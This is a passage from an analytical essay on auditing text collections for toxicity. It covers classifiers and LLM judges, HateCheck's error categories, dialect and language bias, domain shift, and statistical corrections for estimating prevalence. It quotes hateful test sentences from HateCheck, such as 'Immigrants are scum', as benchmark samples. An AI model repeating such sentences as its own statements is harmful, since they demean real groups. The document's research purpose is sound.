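Detoxify is the most widely used open alternative. An auditor can keep a fixed copy of it, but it covers only seven languages to Perspective's 18. OpenAI's free moderation service has 13 fixed categories, and OpenAI can change the model without renaming it, so, as with Perspective, the same text could get different scores at different times.

A more flexible option is to give a language model a written definition and ask it to judge each text. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma were made for this, but general-purpose models can do it too. Anyone can then read the definition, and an auditor can choose one that fits what the audit is meant to measure. The prompt can also specify whose judgment to predict. For example, one version of the question in *From Fallback to Frontline* is how toxic a comment is from a non-binary person's perspective.

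But whoever writes the prompt now makes the decisions that Jigsaw used to make. They choose the definition, the possible answers, any examples and the threshold. Arnett and colleagues found that adding examples to their prompt tended to raise the toxicity ratings, even where higher ratings weren't appropriate. Hartmann and colleagues say that researchers track prompt versions no more carefully than Jigsaw tracked its models.

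Evidence is mixed on how well language models agree with people about toxicity. *How Growing Toxicity Manifests* tested several small models and found a "reasonably strong" correlation with human ratings. Yue and Vance ran a much larger test on 1.25 million news comments, 7.6% of which had been labelled toxic by at least half of their human raters. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Some of the language models' results come from a 5% sample.

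| Labeller | Comments marked toxic | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| One human rater | 10.0% | 0.43 |
| Detoxify, threshold of 0.6 | 3.8% | 0.44 |
| Detoxify, threshold set to match the human rate | 7.6% | 0.50 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, choosing from four answers | 22.3% | 0.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, choosing from four answers | 27.1% | 0.23 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, rating from 0 to 100, matched | 7.5% | 0.31 |
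| Claude Sonnet 5.5, rating from 0 to 100, matched | 7.5% | 0.33 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, choosing from four answers | 57.0% | 0.10 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, matched | 7.5% | 0.22 |

Qwen marks either 57% or 7.5% of the comments as toxic, depending only on the threshold. Neither figure usefully estimates how common toxicity is, because the first is far too high and the second comes from setting the threshold to match the human labels. Haiku, which chooses from four possible answers, finds 65% of the toxic comments, but only about 22% of the comments it marks as toxic are toxic by the human vote.

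The table probably overstates how well Detoxify performs, because its training labels follow a similar scheme to the test labels. Another version of Detoxify, whose training data included Civil Comments labels, scored 0.71, well above the score of a single human rater.

Some of the language models' disagreements with people are clearly errors, though. Haiku marked "I recommend you also read this awesome article" as toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". Among comments that people considered non-toxic, it marked as toxic 12% of those without any form of "you" and 51% of those with four or more. Yue and Vance did not test the most capable models of late 2026, which may do better.

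Giving Haiku more context didn't solve the problem. In an earlier study, human raters who saw the comment each reply was answering called 1.2% of the replies toxic, compared with 7.2% for raters who saw the replies alone. Haiku instead marked more replies as toxic when it had the context.

People can also check part of a language model's work. In *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026), a language model labels discussions between programmers, a second program picks out the labels most likely to be wrong, and people review only those. This saves a lot of reading, but mistakes the second program misses remain in the results.

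### The German Commons result

Labeling billions of paragraphs with a large language model takes a long time, so developers may use one to label a sample and then train a small classifier on the labels. Celadon, one such classifier, processes 100,000 texts in about 5 minutes, compared with 205 minutes for Llama 3.1 on the same hardware.

Arnett and colleagues chose Llama after comparing three models' ratings with human labels on about 15 passages. GPT-3.5 tended to give lower ratings than people did, and Claude 3 Haiku higher ones. They then used Llama to label two million passages and trained Celadon on about 640,000 of them. On other passages, Celadon's accuracy was between 70% and 75%, depending on the category, weighted so that the many zero scores didn't dominate. This test treated Llama's labels as the correct answers, so it measures how well Celadon reproduces Llama's labels. The only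 comparison with human judgment was on the 15 or so passages used to choose Llama.

Celadon gives each text a score from 0 to 3 in each of its five categories. A text gets 0 if it mentions prejudice or violence objectively, and 3 if it openly promotes hatred or calls for violence. Arnett and colleagues add up the five scores and classify a text as toxic if the total is 7 or more, and mildly toxic if it is between 4 and 6. A text with a lower total is mildly toxic if it scored 3 in one category, and non-toxic otherwise.

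Gienapp and colleagues used Celadon on the German Commons but seem to have confused the total with the scores for single categories. Their finding that no paragraph scored above 3 is therefore uninformative, because 3 is the maximum for a category, however hateful the paragraph. Here are their results, rounded to whole percentages:

| Category | Score 0 | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
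| Disability | 99% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gender and sexuality | 98% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Race and origin | 94% | 1% | 4% | 1% |
| Religion | 97% | 2% | 1% | 0% |
| Violence | 86% | 11% | 3% | 1% |

About 1% of the 385,467 paragraphs, or roughly 3,900, got the highest possible score for race and origin, and about as many got it for violence. Under Arnett and colleagues' rules, all of these count as at least mildly toxic. Another 4% scored 2 for race and origin, a score meant for text that clearly expresses biased beliefs.

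The figure of 95% of paragraphs scoring 0 is also easy to misread, because it is an average over the five categories. At most 86% of paragraphs can score 0 in all five, because only 86% score 0 for violence. The share could be as low as about 74% if no paragraph scores above 0 in more than one category.

The collection may still contain little toxic text. Most of the scores above 0 are for violence, and Llama was very sensitive to any description of violent events, so an ordinary newspaper report about a war might score above 0. But the published results don't show that toxicity is minimal. To show that, Gienapp and colleagues would have to add up the five scores for each paragraph, report how many totals reach 4 or 7, and have people read a sample to check the scores.

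## Which texts do toxicity classifiers misjudge?

An auditor who accepts a classifier's definition of toxicity still needs to know which texts it gets wrong. Take this invented story:

> "Get in here, you ugly bastard," said Tom, and hugged his oldest friend. Ravi grinned and handed him the wine. Tom's mother shook Ravi's hand. "How lovely that you could come," she said. "I've counted the spoons, so do make yourself at home."

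A reader sees that Tom is fond of Ravi and that Tom's mother has just called Ravi a thief. A classifier trained on tweets would probably rate Tom's greeting as more toxic than his mother's remark, because "bastard" is common in abusive tweets, while "lovely" and "spoons" don't raise the score. If an editor cut the greeting, the score would fall, but the cruel remark would remain.

Toxicity classifiers make most of their errors by flagging harmless texts that contain words common in abuse, or by missing abuse that doesn't contain such words.

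### HateCheck

In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) looked for such errors systematically by borrowing a method from software testing, where developers test each function of a program separately. They chose 29 kinds of statement to test after reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 people at organisations that deal with online hate. Eighteen kinds are hateful, and the other 11 are harmless but resemble hateful ones, so a classifier that relies on words alone will misjudge them.

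Most of the test sentences come from templates. For example, "I hate [group]" becomes seven sentences, about women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Five people labelled each sentence, and Röttger and colleagues dropped it if fewer than four agreed with the intended label. The remaining 3,728 sentences average about nine words.

The table shows the share of cases that two systems classified correctly in the original test. One is BERT, a language model from 2018, which Röttger and colleagues trained on Davidson and colleagues' tweet dataset. (The classifier in the *ePiC* audit was trained on the same tweets but is a simpler kind of model.) The other is Perspective's score for attacks on identity, with a threshold of 0.5.

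| Kind of statement | Example | Hateful? | BERT | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral mention of a group | "I live with two Muslims." | No | 20.6% | 84.1% |
| Praise for a group | "I love immigrants." | No | 21.7% | 54.0% |
| Negated hate | "No Muslim deserves to die." | No | 12.8% | 3.8% |
| Reclaimed slur | "We fought hard for queer rights." | No | 39.5% | 28.4% |
| Hate quoted to condemn it | "Statements like 'immigrants are scum' are deeply hurtful." | No | 26.6% | 15.6% |
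| Swearing without a target | "That's a great f\*cking idea." | No | 99.0% | 98.0% |
| Insult to an individual | "You make me sick." | No | 27.7% | 84.6% |
| Explicit dehumanisation | "Immigrants are scum." | Yes | 91.4% | 98.6% |
| Implied hate | "Immigrants belong in a zoo." | Yes | 71.4% | 85.0% |

Overall, Perspective caught 89.5% of the hateful cases but got only 48.2% of the harmless ones right. SiftNinja, another commercial product, got 86.6% of the harmless cases right, mainly because it rarely flagged anything, and it caught only 9% of the hateful ones.

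These systems are now outdated, but the *ePiC* audit dates from the same period. Its classifier labelled no story as hate speech, so its only possible errors were hateful stories it missed.

### Why harmless texts raise false alarms

Hartmann and colleagues recount that Perspective scored "I am a gay man" as toxic in Jigsaw's early tests. Dixon and colleagues, who published the finding in 2018, traced such errors to the training data, in which words for some groups appeared disproportionately often in toxic comments. Suppose that 10% of all training comments are toxic, but 60% of those containing the word "gay" are. A model trained on these comments will treat the word itself as evidence of toxicity.

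Dialect can have the same effect. Maronikolakis, Baader and Schütze (2022), in *Analyzing Hate Speech Data along Racial, Gender and Intersectional Axes*, used a program to sort tweets collected by Davidson and colleagues by dialect. The labellers had called 93.2% of the tweets in African-American English offensive, compared with 40.7% of those in standard American English. A BERT model trained on a sample of these tweets reproduced the gap (94.1% and 40.5%). Training on equal numbers of tweets in each dialect didn't narrow it (95.1% and 39.2%), presumably because the labels were unchanged.

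Some of the gap may come from the sampling, since the search only collected tweets containing a term from a hate-speech lexicon. But the labellers contributed too. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) describes a 2019 experiment in which Sap and colleagues told labellers the likely dialect of a tweet, which made them significantly less likely to call tweets in African-American English offensive. Hartmann and colleagues say that Perspective also over-flags the dialect, and they cite Xu and colleagues (2021) for the same problem in academic classifiers.

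The bias differs between labels. In the dataset of Davidson and colleagues, labellers called 4.0% of tweets in African-American English hateful, compared with 7.5% of those in standard English. In another collection of tweets, the figures were 17.6% and 4.9%. An audit that counts only hate speech could therefore over-flag or under-flag text in African-American English, depending on the classifier's training data.

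Reclaimed slurs are insults that members of a group use for themselves, often in solidarity. In HateCheck, the same word appears in both hateful and harmless sentences, so a system that has learned to treat the word as hateful will flag the harmless sentences too. Mock insults, like Tom's greeting, cause similar errors. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Dias Oliva and colleagues, in which a toxicity service scored the Twitter accounts of many prominent American drag queens as more toxic than those of white nationalists. Drag queens often trade mock insults as practice for coping with real hostility.

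People who argue against hate often quote it. Almost all the words in "Statements like 'immigrants are scum' are deeply hurtful" could also appear in an attack, and only the framing shows that the writer condemns the quotation. Negation is even harder for a classifier to catch because a single "no" or "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning.

Whether swearing causes false alarms depends on what a score is meant to measure. Both systems in the table classified untargeted swearing almost perfectly, but their task was to detect hate. A general toxicity score may rise with any swear word, as Detoxify's developers warn.

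### Why abuse goes unnoticed

Implied hate relies on what the reader already knows. "Immigrants belong in a zoo" is an insult only because zoos are for animals, and it contains no obvious word for a classifier trained on slurs and threats to detect. *ePiC*'s stories might well contain this kind of cruelty, since the crowd workers were asked to express a meaning without stating it.

Some messages are impossible to judge from their words alone. Sabadin and colleagues give the example "don't tell your mum about our chats", sent to a 13-year-old. The message is a warning sign of sexual grooming if it comes from an unknown adult, but harmless if it comes from an older sister planning a surprise present. A tool that receives only the text has to give it the same score in both cases.

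People who expect moderation also disguise their wording. Perspective flagged 98.6% of explicit dehumanisation in HateCheck, but only 68.2% of hateful sentences in which digits replaced letters. Other writers use a harmless word as a code for a group, and a classifier trained before the code spread can't recognise it. Antisemitism often takes this form, and Hartmann and colleagues cite a study that found Perspective could detect it only at a very basic level.

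### Other languages

A classifier may miss far more toxic text in a language it had little training data for. Hartmann and colleagues cite an abusive Hindi word that Perspective scored at 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97.

In *Toxic Bias*, Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2025) found that Perspective scored German text as more toxic than text in other languages, even when the content was the same. A platform that used these scores to moderate tweets would act on four times as many German tweets as English translations of the same tweets. An auditor comparing a German dataset with an English one could mistake this bias for a difference between the writers.

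Newer systems still have uneven coverage. Sabadin and colleagues tested five openly available ones in eleven languages, with HateCheck and its multilingual version. (Two of the three researchers work for a company that builds systems for online safety.) They compared the share of implied hate that each system missed with the share of harmless look-alikes, such as counterspeech and negated hate, that it flagged. Here are four of the languages for the two largest systems, both from 2025:

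| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard 8B: implied hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: implied hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 60.7% | 0.7% |
| German | 31.0% | 15.9% | 65.4% | 5.5% |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 69.0% | 15.9% |
| Hindi in Latin script | 19.9% | 77.1% | 56.7% | 40.0% |

Qwen3Guard flags less Hindi of any kind, including harmless Hindi, so it would seem to treat Hindi best if an auditor looked only at false alarms. PolyGuard misses almost no implied hate in English, but it also flags most of the harmless sentences. Both were built to screen requests to chatbots under a broad safety policy, so they might do better at that task than at recognising hate speech.

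General-purpose language models vary just as much. *SEAHateCheck* (2026), a version of the test for Southeast Asian languages, reports that Gemini caught 93% of the implied hate in Tamil and DeepSeek caught 29%, although DeepSeek caught 77% of direct threats.

Test results in different languages aren't fully comparable, however. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) leaves out reclaimed slurs because most of its ten languages have no direct equivalents. A system's average on the English test therefore includes one of the hardest categories, which is missing from its averages on the other tests.

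### Current language models

Language models that read whole sentences should judge quotations better than a model that weighs single words, but this improvement took time. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) reports HateCheck results for three older models, each given several definitions of hate speech. On average, Llama 3 misjudged 94% of the sentences that quote hate to condemn it, Flan-T5 85% and Mistral 77%. Llama 3 also misjudged 71% of the reclaimed slurs, but only 8% of the neutral mentions of groups.

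In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested four newer models in September 2026: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. All four had a balanced accuracy (the average of recall and specificity) above 95%. Wang and Song single out MiniMax for errors on quoted hate, but it misjudged only 27 of the 173 cases (16%). The improvement is large, though some of HateCheck's sentences may have been in the models' training data, since HateCheck has been public for years.

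Classifiers still miss hateful sentences about women more often than those about other groups. In the original test, the BERT model got only 35% of the template sentences about women right, compared with 69% to 74% for the other groups. A likely cause is that Davidson and colleagues' labellers had treated sexist slurs as offensive rather than hateful. Wang and Song compared results on 325 hateful templates that exist for all seven groups. Hy4 missed 30 of the sentences about women, or 9%, against an average of about 1% for the other groups. DeepSeek missed 16, a rate 4.4 percentage points above its average for the other groups.

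Wang and Song also prompted the models to explain their answers. In its explanations, Hy4 classified "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike of one individual, but the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. This contrast appeared in 22 of the 30 templates that Hy4 missed for women. The explanations are consistent with the errors, though they may not reflect how the model reached its answers.

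A clearer prompt didn't solve the problem. When Wang and Song added HateCheck's definition, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, Hy4's gap for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points, a change that could be due to chance. Its gap for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points because the definition includes national origin but not immigration. An auditor who writes a definition for a language model therefore has to test how it affects the model's classifications.

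### Accuracy on ordinary tweets

Test sentences are clearer than most real text, and hate is much more common among them. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) measured how classifiers perform on ordinary tweets, using 240,000 drawn at random from 21 September 2022 and covering eight languages and four English-speaking countries. Three trained people labelled each tweet. On average, 0.7% were hateful.

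Tonneau and colleagues report average precision, which is high when a classifier scores hateful texts above the others. Across the classifiers they tested, it was 87.2% on HateCheck, 40% on the datasets researchers usually use, and 9.4% on random tweets.

Part of this fall comes from the difference in how many texts are hateful. A classifier that sorted texts at random would have an average precision about equal to the share of hateful texts, which is 69% in the English HateCheck and 0.7% in the tweets. So 87.2% is only about 1.3 times the random score, while 9.4% is roughly 13 times. But the classifiers were still poor at finding hate. Even the best one for each language or country never had both precision and recall above 50% at the same threshold.

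Offensive tweets that attacked no group made up 32% of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample. Other false alarms quoted hate or would have become hateful with a small change. A disproportionate number of the misses were attacks on political groups or on people because of their gender.

Some of the political misses come from differing definitions of hate speech. Tonneau and colleagues count "Greens are vermin" as hate speech, and political hate makes up as much as 66% of all hate in their German sample. HateCheck's definition doesn't count political groups as protected, so a classifier built on a similar definition would be right to leave that tweet unmarked.

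The results also have two limits. All of the classifiers date from 2024 or earlier, and the only language models among them were small, so current models may do much better. Some samples also contain very little hate; the one for Kenya has only 31 hateful tweets.

### Fiction, old newspapers and other unfamiliar text

Many datasets contain no tweets or online comments. When an auditor runs a tool on text that differs from the text it was trained on, its error rates change. This difference is called *domain shift*. The new text may contain words and spellings that were rare in the training text, or use the same words in a different sense.

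Arnett and colleagues found both problems when they ran a classifier for modern web text on old books and newspapers. A passage from the Bible about which animals people may eat scored 0.99. Arnett and colleagues suspect that the archaic language raised the score, although the passage also mentions boiling a kid in its mother's milk and selling meat to "an alien". A French text about church bells scored 0.97. It includes an inscription in which a donor thanks God for winning a lawsuit, but it is mostly in capital letters and full of scanning errors. In one collection of newspapers, the researchers found many uses of the word "bitch", all referring to dogs or other animals.

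They picked these examples from among the highest scores, so we can't tell how common such errors are. It also wouldn't be safe to ignore every high score in historical text. Arnett and colleagues themselves gave the highest score for racial bias to a newspaper article that predicted a Black candidate would be kept out of Congress.

A novelist can describe cruelty without endorsing it, and a murderer's threats in a crime novel aren't aimed at any real person. Whether those threats should count as toxic depends on the purpose of the audit. A teacher choosing stories for young children may want to know about every threat, while a researcher looking for hateful authors would treat most of them as false alarms. The newspaper report of a man who attacked his mother with a razor scored 0.99 in Arnett and colleagues' test, and a similar scene in a novel would probably score just as high.

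Toxicity classifiers can also misjudge legal and business prose. A court judgment may quote a defendant's threats and slurs in full, and a tool that can't handle quotations may label the judgment abusive. But real discrimination in such documents is often politely worded, so a classifier can miss it. Many American property deeds from the early twentieth century barred sales to Black buyers in the same dry language as the clauses about fences.

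Toxicity scores may also provide little information about mostly civil text. *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News* (2021) compared Perspective's scores with people's ratings of three news programmes. People saw clear differences in civility between the programmes, but Perspective's scores didn't reliably distinguish them and were mostly noise for civil and borderline passages. Gervais and colleagues (2025) also found that Perspective performed poorly on incivility in congressional tweets, with a best F1 of 0.33. If precision and recall were equal, Perspective would have detected a third of the uncivil tweets, and two thirds of the tweets it flagged would have been civil. Both results reflect domain shift as well as the difference between toxicity and incivility, and we can't tell how much each contributed.

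A classifier has more chances to make a mistake in a long document. If it wrongly marks 1% of harmless paragraphs as toxic and its errors are independent, a harmless document of 100 paragraphs has a 63% chance of containing at least one marked paragraph. An auditor who counts every document with a marked paragraph as toxic will mostly be measuring length. Averaging the paragraph scores can instead hide a toxic paragraph. If one vicious paragraph scores 0.95 and the other 99 score 0.03, the document's average is about 0.04.

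### When people disagree

All of these error rates are measured against human labels, but people often disagree about what is toxic. HateCheck avoids this problem by leaving out disputed sentences and whole categories such as hateful jokes. It is therefore a fair test of obvious cases, but a classifier could pass it and still misjudge less obvious ones.

If nearly all readers agree and the tool doesn't, the tool is wrong, as in the church bells example. In other cases, readers disagree because they lack information. Labellers who learned a tweet's likely dialect changed their judgments, and readers might forgive Tom's mother if they knew she makes the spoon joke to every guest.

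Other misjudgments come from differing definitions of hate speech. All four models in Wang and Song's test misjudged the same 26 HateCheck sentences, about nine times as many as expected if their errors were independent. Of these, 24 targeted an individual or a group that HateCheck doesn't protect, as in "You are human garbage." The models labeled these sentences as hate speech, contrary to HateCheck's definition. An auditor can settle such cases by choosing a definition and stating it.

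Some disagreement remains even when people have the same text and definition. In Sabadin and colleagues' French test, annotators labelled 55% of the harmless look-alikes as hateful. Three of the systems did about as well as individual annotators or better, but only because the annotators' accuracy was so low. Sabadin and colleagues also describe a study in which labellers with more racist beliefs tended to rate language attacking Black people as less toxic than others did, but African-American English as more toxic.

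A majority vote can produce an unstable label in such cases. Suppose 40% of a large pool of labellers consider a sentence hateful. A random panel of three will call it hateful 35% of the time, and two such panels will reach different verdicts 46% of the time. If a classifier disagrees with one of these panels, it would be odd to call that an error. An auditor could instead report what share of people consider the sentence hateful and who those people were.

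High overall agreement between labellers can hide disagreement about hate. The three labellers in *HateDay* agreed on 93.4% of tweets, but most tweets are clearly harmless and therefore easy to agree on. Among the hateful tweets, labellers had disagreed more often about those that classifiers missed than about those they caught, so some of the misses were tweets that people also found difficult.

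### Can an auditor allow for known errors?

A flawed tool can still be useful if its errors are known and stable. For example, if Perspective overrated the toxicity of all German text by the same amount, a researcher could still use it to compare two German newspapers, but not to compare a German newspaper with an English one.

Comparing toxicity across texts with a classifier works only if its error rates are the same for each group of texts. Suppose a newspaper printed 1,000 hateful paragraphs in 1990 and another 1,000 in 2020. If a classifier finds 60% of them in both years, it correctly shows no change. But if writers had switched from slurs to hints by 2020, the classifier might find only 40% of that year's hateful paragraphs, and hate would seem to have fallen by a third.

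An error rate also depends on the texts used to measure it. In Wang and Song's test, GLM wrongly marked as hateful 10.4% of the harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. But when they compared only sentences that exist for every group, the excess for Black people was 3.6 percentage points. Eight of GLM's 13 false alarms about Black people were reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes only for some groups. An auditor who used the 10.4% rate to correct a count of flagged sentences in company reports would subtract far too much, because such reports contain hardly any reclaimed slurs.

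Measurements of Perspective's bias also apply only while the tool stays the same, so any of Jigsaw's unannounced updates could make them outdated.

No correction can make a toxicity score useful if the score contains almost no information. PolyGuard scores a randomly chosen case of implied hate higher than a randomly chosen harmless look-alike 87% of the time in English, but only 59% of the time in Arabic and 54% in Hindi written in Latin script. Guessing would achieve 50%. Knowing these figures precisely doesn't help an auditor estimate how much implied hate an Arabic dataset contains.

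## What does a low or zero toxicity rate prove?

The appendix of *ePiC* reports that Davidson and colleagues' classifier found no hate speech in the 2,500 stories. In the main text, Ghosh and Srivastava describe this result as the absence of any hate speech, which is a stronger claim because the classifier could have missed some.

### How many hateful stories could there be?

Suppose that K stories are hateful and that the classifier finds each one with probability s, its recall. If its misses are independent, the chance that it finds none of them is

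(1 − s)^K

With a recall of 61% and three hateful stories, this is 0.39 × 0.39 × 0.39, or 5.9%. With four, it is 2.3%. By the usual convention, a result rules out a number if that number would produce the result less than 5% of the time. Finding no hate speech therefore rules out four hateful stories, but not three. With a lower recall, it rules out much less:

| Recall | Most hateful stories not ruled out | Share of the dataset |
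|---|---|---|
| 61% | 3 | 0.1% |
| 20% | 13 | 0.5% |
| 5% | 58 | 2.3% |

The recall of 61% was measured on tweets, and recall on stories is probably lower. Davidson and colleagues trained their final model on the whole dataset and used it to label the same tweets. If they calculated the recall from those labels, 61% would be too high even for new tweets. All of the tweets also contained a term from a hate-speech lexicon, and people who write short stories for pay have little reason to use such terms.

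The lack of false alarms also suggests that the error rates for tweets don't apply to stories. The classifier wrongly labelled about 2% of innocuous tweets as hate speech. At that rate, it would have flagged about 50 of 2,500 harmless stories, but it flagged none. It is probably also much less likely to flag hateful stories than hateful tweets, which would put its recall on stories below the 61% for tweets, though nobody has measured how far below.

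### Why the misses may not be independent

The formula treats each hateful story as a separate coin toss, but a classifier that misses one will probably miss similar ones for the same reason. Davidson and colleagues found that the hateful tweets their classifier labelled as harmless mostly contained no slurs or swear words. In one, the writer denied that anyone except Anglo-Saxon Protestants had a right to live in the United States.

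Hateful stories in *ePiC* could easily resemble each other, since one worker wrote 168 stories and each proverb has ten. Suppose one worker wrote all the hateful stories in the same style, so that the classifier finds either all of them or none. With a recall of 61%, it has a 39% chance of finding none, whether there are three such stories or 168, so a result of zero would not rule out any number in that range. The real situation is probably less extreme, but any such resemblance means that the numbers in the table are too low.

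Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) describe a misleading zero from their own company in *Catching One in Five*. An automatic check looked for failures in conversations with a chatbot that takes orders for a coffee brand. It flagged nothing in 100 test conversations, but human reviewers found 23 defects. In an earlier look at recurring problems in some of these conversations, the check had caught two out of nine. If its recall were 22% and the defects were independent, the chance of missing all 23 would be about 0.3%.

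The check missed these cases because it responded only to crashes and a few fixed rules. It ignored the notes a language model had written about possible bugs in 125 of 220 conversations. An auditor can catch this kind of problem by adding some obviously hateful texts to the dataset and seeing whether the tool flags them. This doesn't measure recall on real cases, but if the tool misses the planted texts, a toxicity rate of zero from it is no evidence that the dataset is clean.

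Reading a random sample avoids the problem of dependent misses. If someone reads 300 of the 2,500 stories and finds nothing hateful, up to 23 hateful stories could remain. A tool with 12% recall would give about the same limit, because each story has a 12% chance of being in the sample. But the sample's 12% is known, and similar stories are not especially likely to be missed together. For *ePiC*, reading all the stories would take only a few days and leave nothing to estimate, although people might still disagree about what is hateful.

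### Correcting the flag rate

When a classifier flags some texts, an auditor can try to work out the true prevalence from the flag rate. Epidemiologists have the same problem with imperfect medical tests, and they often use a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it by splitting the positive results into true cases and false alarms:

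Flag rate = recall × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

Solving this for prevalence gives

Prevalence = (flag rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (recall + specificity − 1)

The numerator subtracts the false-alarm rate from the flag rate, and the division corrects for the cases the classifier missed. For example, the classifier of Davidson and colleagues flags 6.93% of tweets, with a recall of 61% and a specificity of 95.9%. The formula then gives 5%, the share of tweets that the coders labelled as hateful.

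Meta reported a flag rate of 0.2% for the text used to train Llama 2. It didn't publish error rates for this text, so the table shows results for that flag rate with an assumed recall of 60% and several possible specificities.

| Specificity | False alarms per 10,000 harmless texts | Corrected prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.33% |
| 99.95% | 5 | 0.25% |
| 99.9% | 10 | 0.17% |
| 99.8% | 20 | 0% |
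| 99.7% | 30 | −0.17% |

All of these specificities would be considered excellent, but across them the corrected prevalence falls from one text in 300 to zero. Recall also matters, but less. With a specificity of 99.9%, halving the recall to 30% doubles the corrected prevalence to 0.33%.

Prevalence can't be negative, so the last row shows that a specificity of 99.7% doesn't fit a flag rate of 0.2%, unless chance explains the mismatch. The formula also gives a negative prevalence for *ePiC*, −3.4%, with a flag rate of zero, a recall of 61% and a specificity of 98%. A higher specificity wouldn't help much, because the result can never be above zero if the tool flagged nothing. As Zhang and colleagues point out, the correction then can't recover any cases.

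A low flag rate can also overstate the prevalence of toxic text. If a classifier has a recall of 60% and a specificity of 99.9%, its misses and false alarms cancel out when the true prevalence is 0.25%. The flag rate overstates the prevalence below that point and understates it above.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that goes to content that breaks its rules. If that share is 0.1% and the false-alarm rate is also 0.1%, about half of the flagged content doesn't break the rules, though it usually comes close. Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected figure, but it corrects for false alarms if their rate exceeds about a tenth of that figure.

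### How precisely must an auditor know the error rates?

To show that a classifier's false-alarm rate is below 0.1%, an auditor needs about 3,000 harmless texts with no false alarms. (If the rate were exactly 0.1%, the chance of seeing none in 3,000 texts would be 5%.) If there is one false alarm, the auditor needs about 4,700 harmless texts. Either sample would be larger than *ePiC*.

When specificity is estimated from a smaller sample, a single result can more than double the corrected rate, as in a medical example from Edwards and colleagues. Of 225 pregnant people who took a rapid HIV test, 12 tested positive, or 5.3%. Correcting for the recall of 94.1% and specificity of 96.9% found in an earlier study lowers the prevalence to 2.4%. But that specificity came from only 32 people without HIV, one of whom had tested positive. If that person had tested negative, the corrected prevalence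 would be 5.7%.

The standard error of the 2.4% estimate is 3.7 percentage points, so the true prevalence could plausibly be anywhere from zero to almost 10%. This range is only approximate. According to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*, Rogan and Gladen's original confidence interval performs poorly because it relies on a normal approximation. An auditor can instead use the bootstrap, repeatedly resampling both the main data and the validation data and recalculating the estimate each time.

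The correction also becomes unstable when recall and specificity add up to little more than 1, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero. If they add up to exactly 1, the classifier flags toxic and harmless texts at the same rate, so the flag rate contains no information about prevalence.

### Lines, documents and thresholds

Llama 2's 0.2% is the share of documents that Meta counted as toxic. Meta scored each line with HateBERT trained on *ToxiGen*, averaged the line scores in each document, and counted the document as toxic if the average was at least 0.5.

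If one line of a 20-line document scores 0.95 and the rest score 0.02, the average is 0.07. Eleven lines would have to score 0.95 for the average to reach 0.5, while in a one-line document a single such line is enough. A vicious comment under a long article would therefore rarely cause the page to be counted as toxic. Meta's figure is better evidence that few documents are toxic throughout than it is for Meta's conclusion that its training data contains a small amount of toxicity.

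Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023), in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, report a figure about 20 times as high for another collection of training text. They divided 339 billion tokens into samples of 2,000 tokens and scored them with Perspective, which gave 4.14% of the samples a score above 0.5. The text isn't necessarily 20 times as toxic as Llama 2's, because the classifier and the unit of analysis also differed.

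The threshold also makes a large difference. These are the shares of the same samples that would count as toxic at three thresholds:

| Threshold | Samples at or above it |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 65.4% |
| 0.2 | 26.4% |
| 0.5 | 4.1% |

Even at a single threshold, the overall rate combines sources with very different rates. The share of samples scoring at least 0.5 ranges from 0.1% in a collection of medical research grants to 18% in a collection of books. A developer could lower the overall rate by adding more grant descriptions, without removing any toxic text.

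Prabhumoye and colleagues also tested whether splitting a document changes its toxicity score. They scored ten documents whole, then split them into pieces of 2,000 or 5,000 characters and averaged the pieces' scores. One document scored 0.09 whole, 0.21 in the smaller pieces and 0.24 in the larger ones. At a threshold of 0.2, three of the ten documents would count as toxic when scored whole, four with the smaller pieces and five with the larger ones.

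A likely reason is that Perspective scores only the first 501 characters of a text, as Hartmann and colleagues found. When a document is split, Perspective scores the beginning of each piece. If the limit already applied at the time, the 4.14% is based on roughly the first twentieth of each sample.

### Drawing a validation sample when toxicity is rare

An auditor can measure a classifier's errors by having people label part of the dataset. But if 0.4% of the texts are toxic, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about four toxic ones, too few to measure recall. The auditor can instead label a larger share of the high-scoring texts, then weight the labelled texts to correct for the uneven sampling.

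Here is an invented example with 100,000 texts and 1,000 labels:

| Classifier score | Texts | Labelled | Toxic among those labelled | Weight of each | Estimated toxic texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 200 | 200 | 120 | 1 | 120 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 4,800 | 300 | 6 | 16 | 96 |
| Below 0.1 | 95,000 | 500 | 1 | 190 | 190 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,000 | 127 | | 406 |

The weight is the number of texts in a row divided by the number labelled. The estimated prevalence is 406 out of 100,000, or 0.41%. Without the weights, it would appear to be 12.7%. In the same table, the classifier's precision at a threshold of 0.5 is 60% (120 out of 200) and its estimated recall is 30% (120 out of 406).

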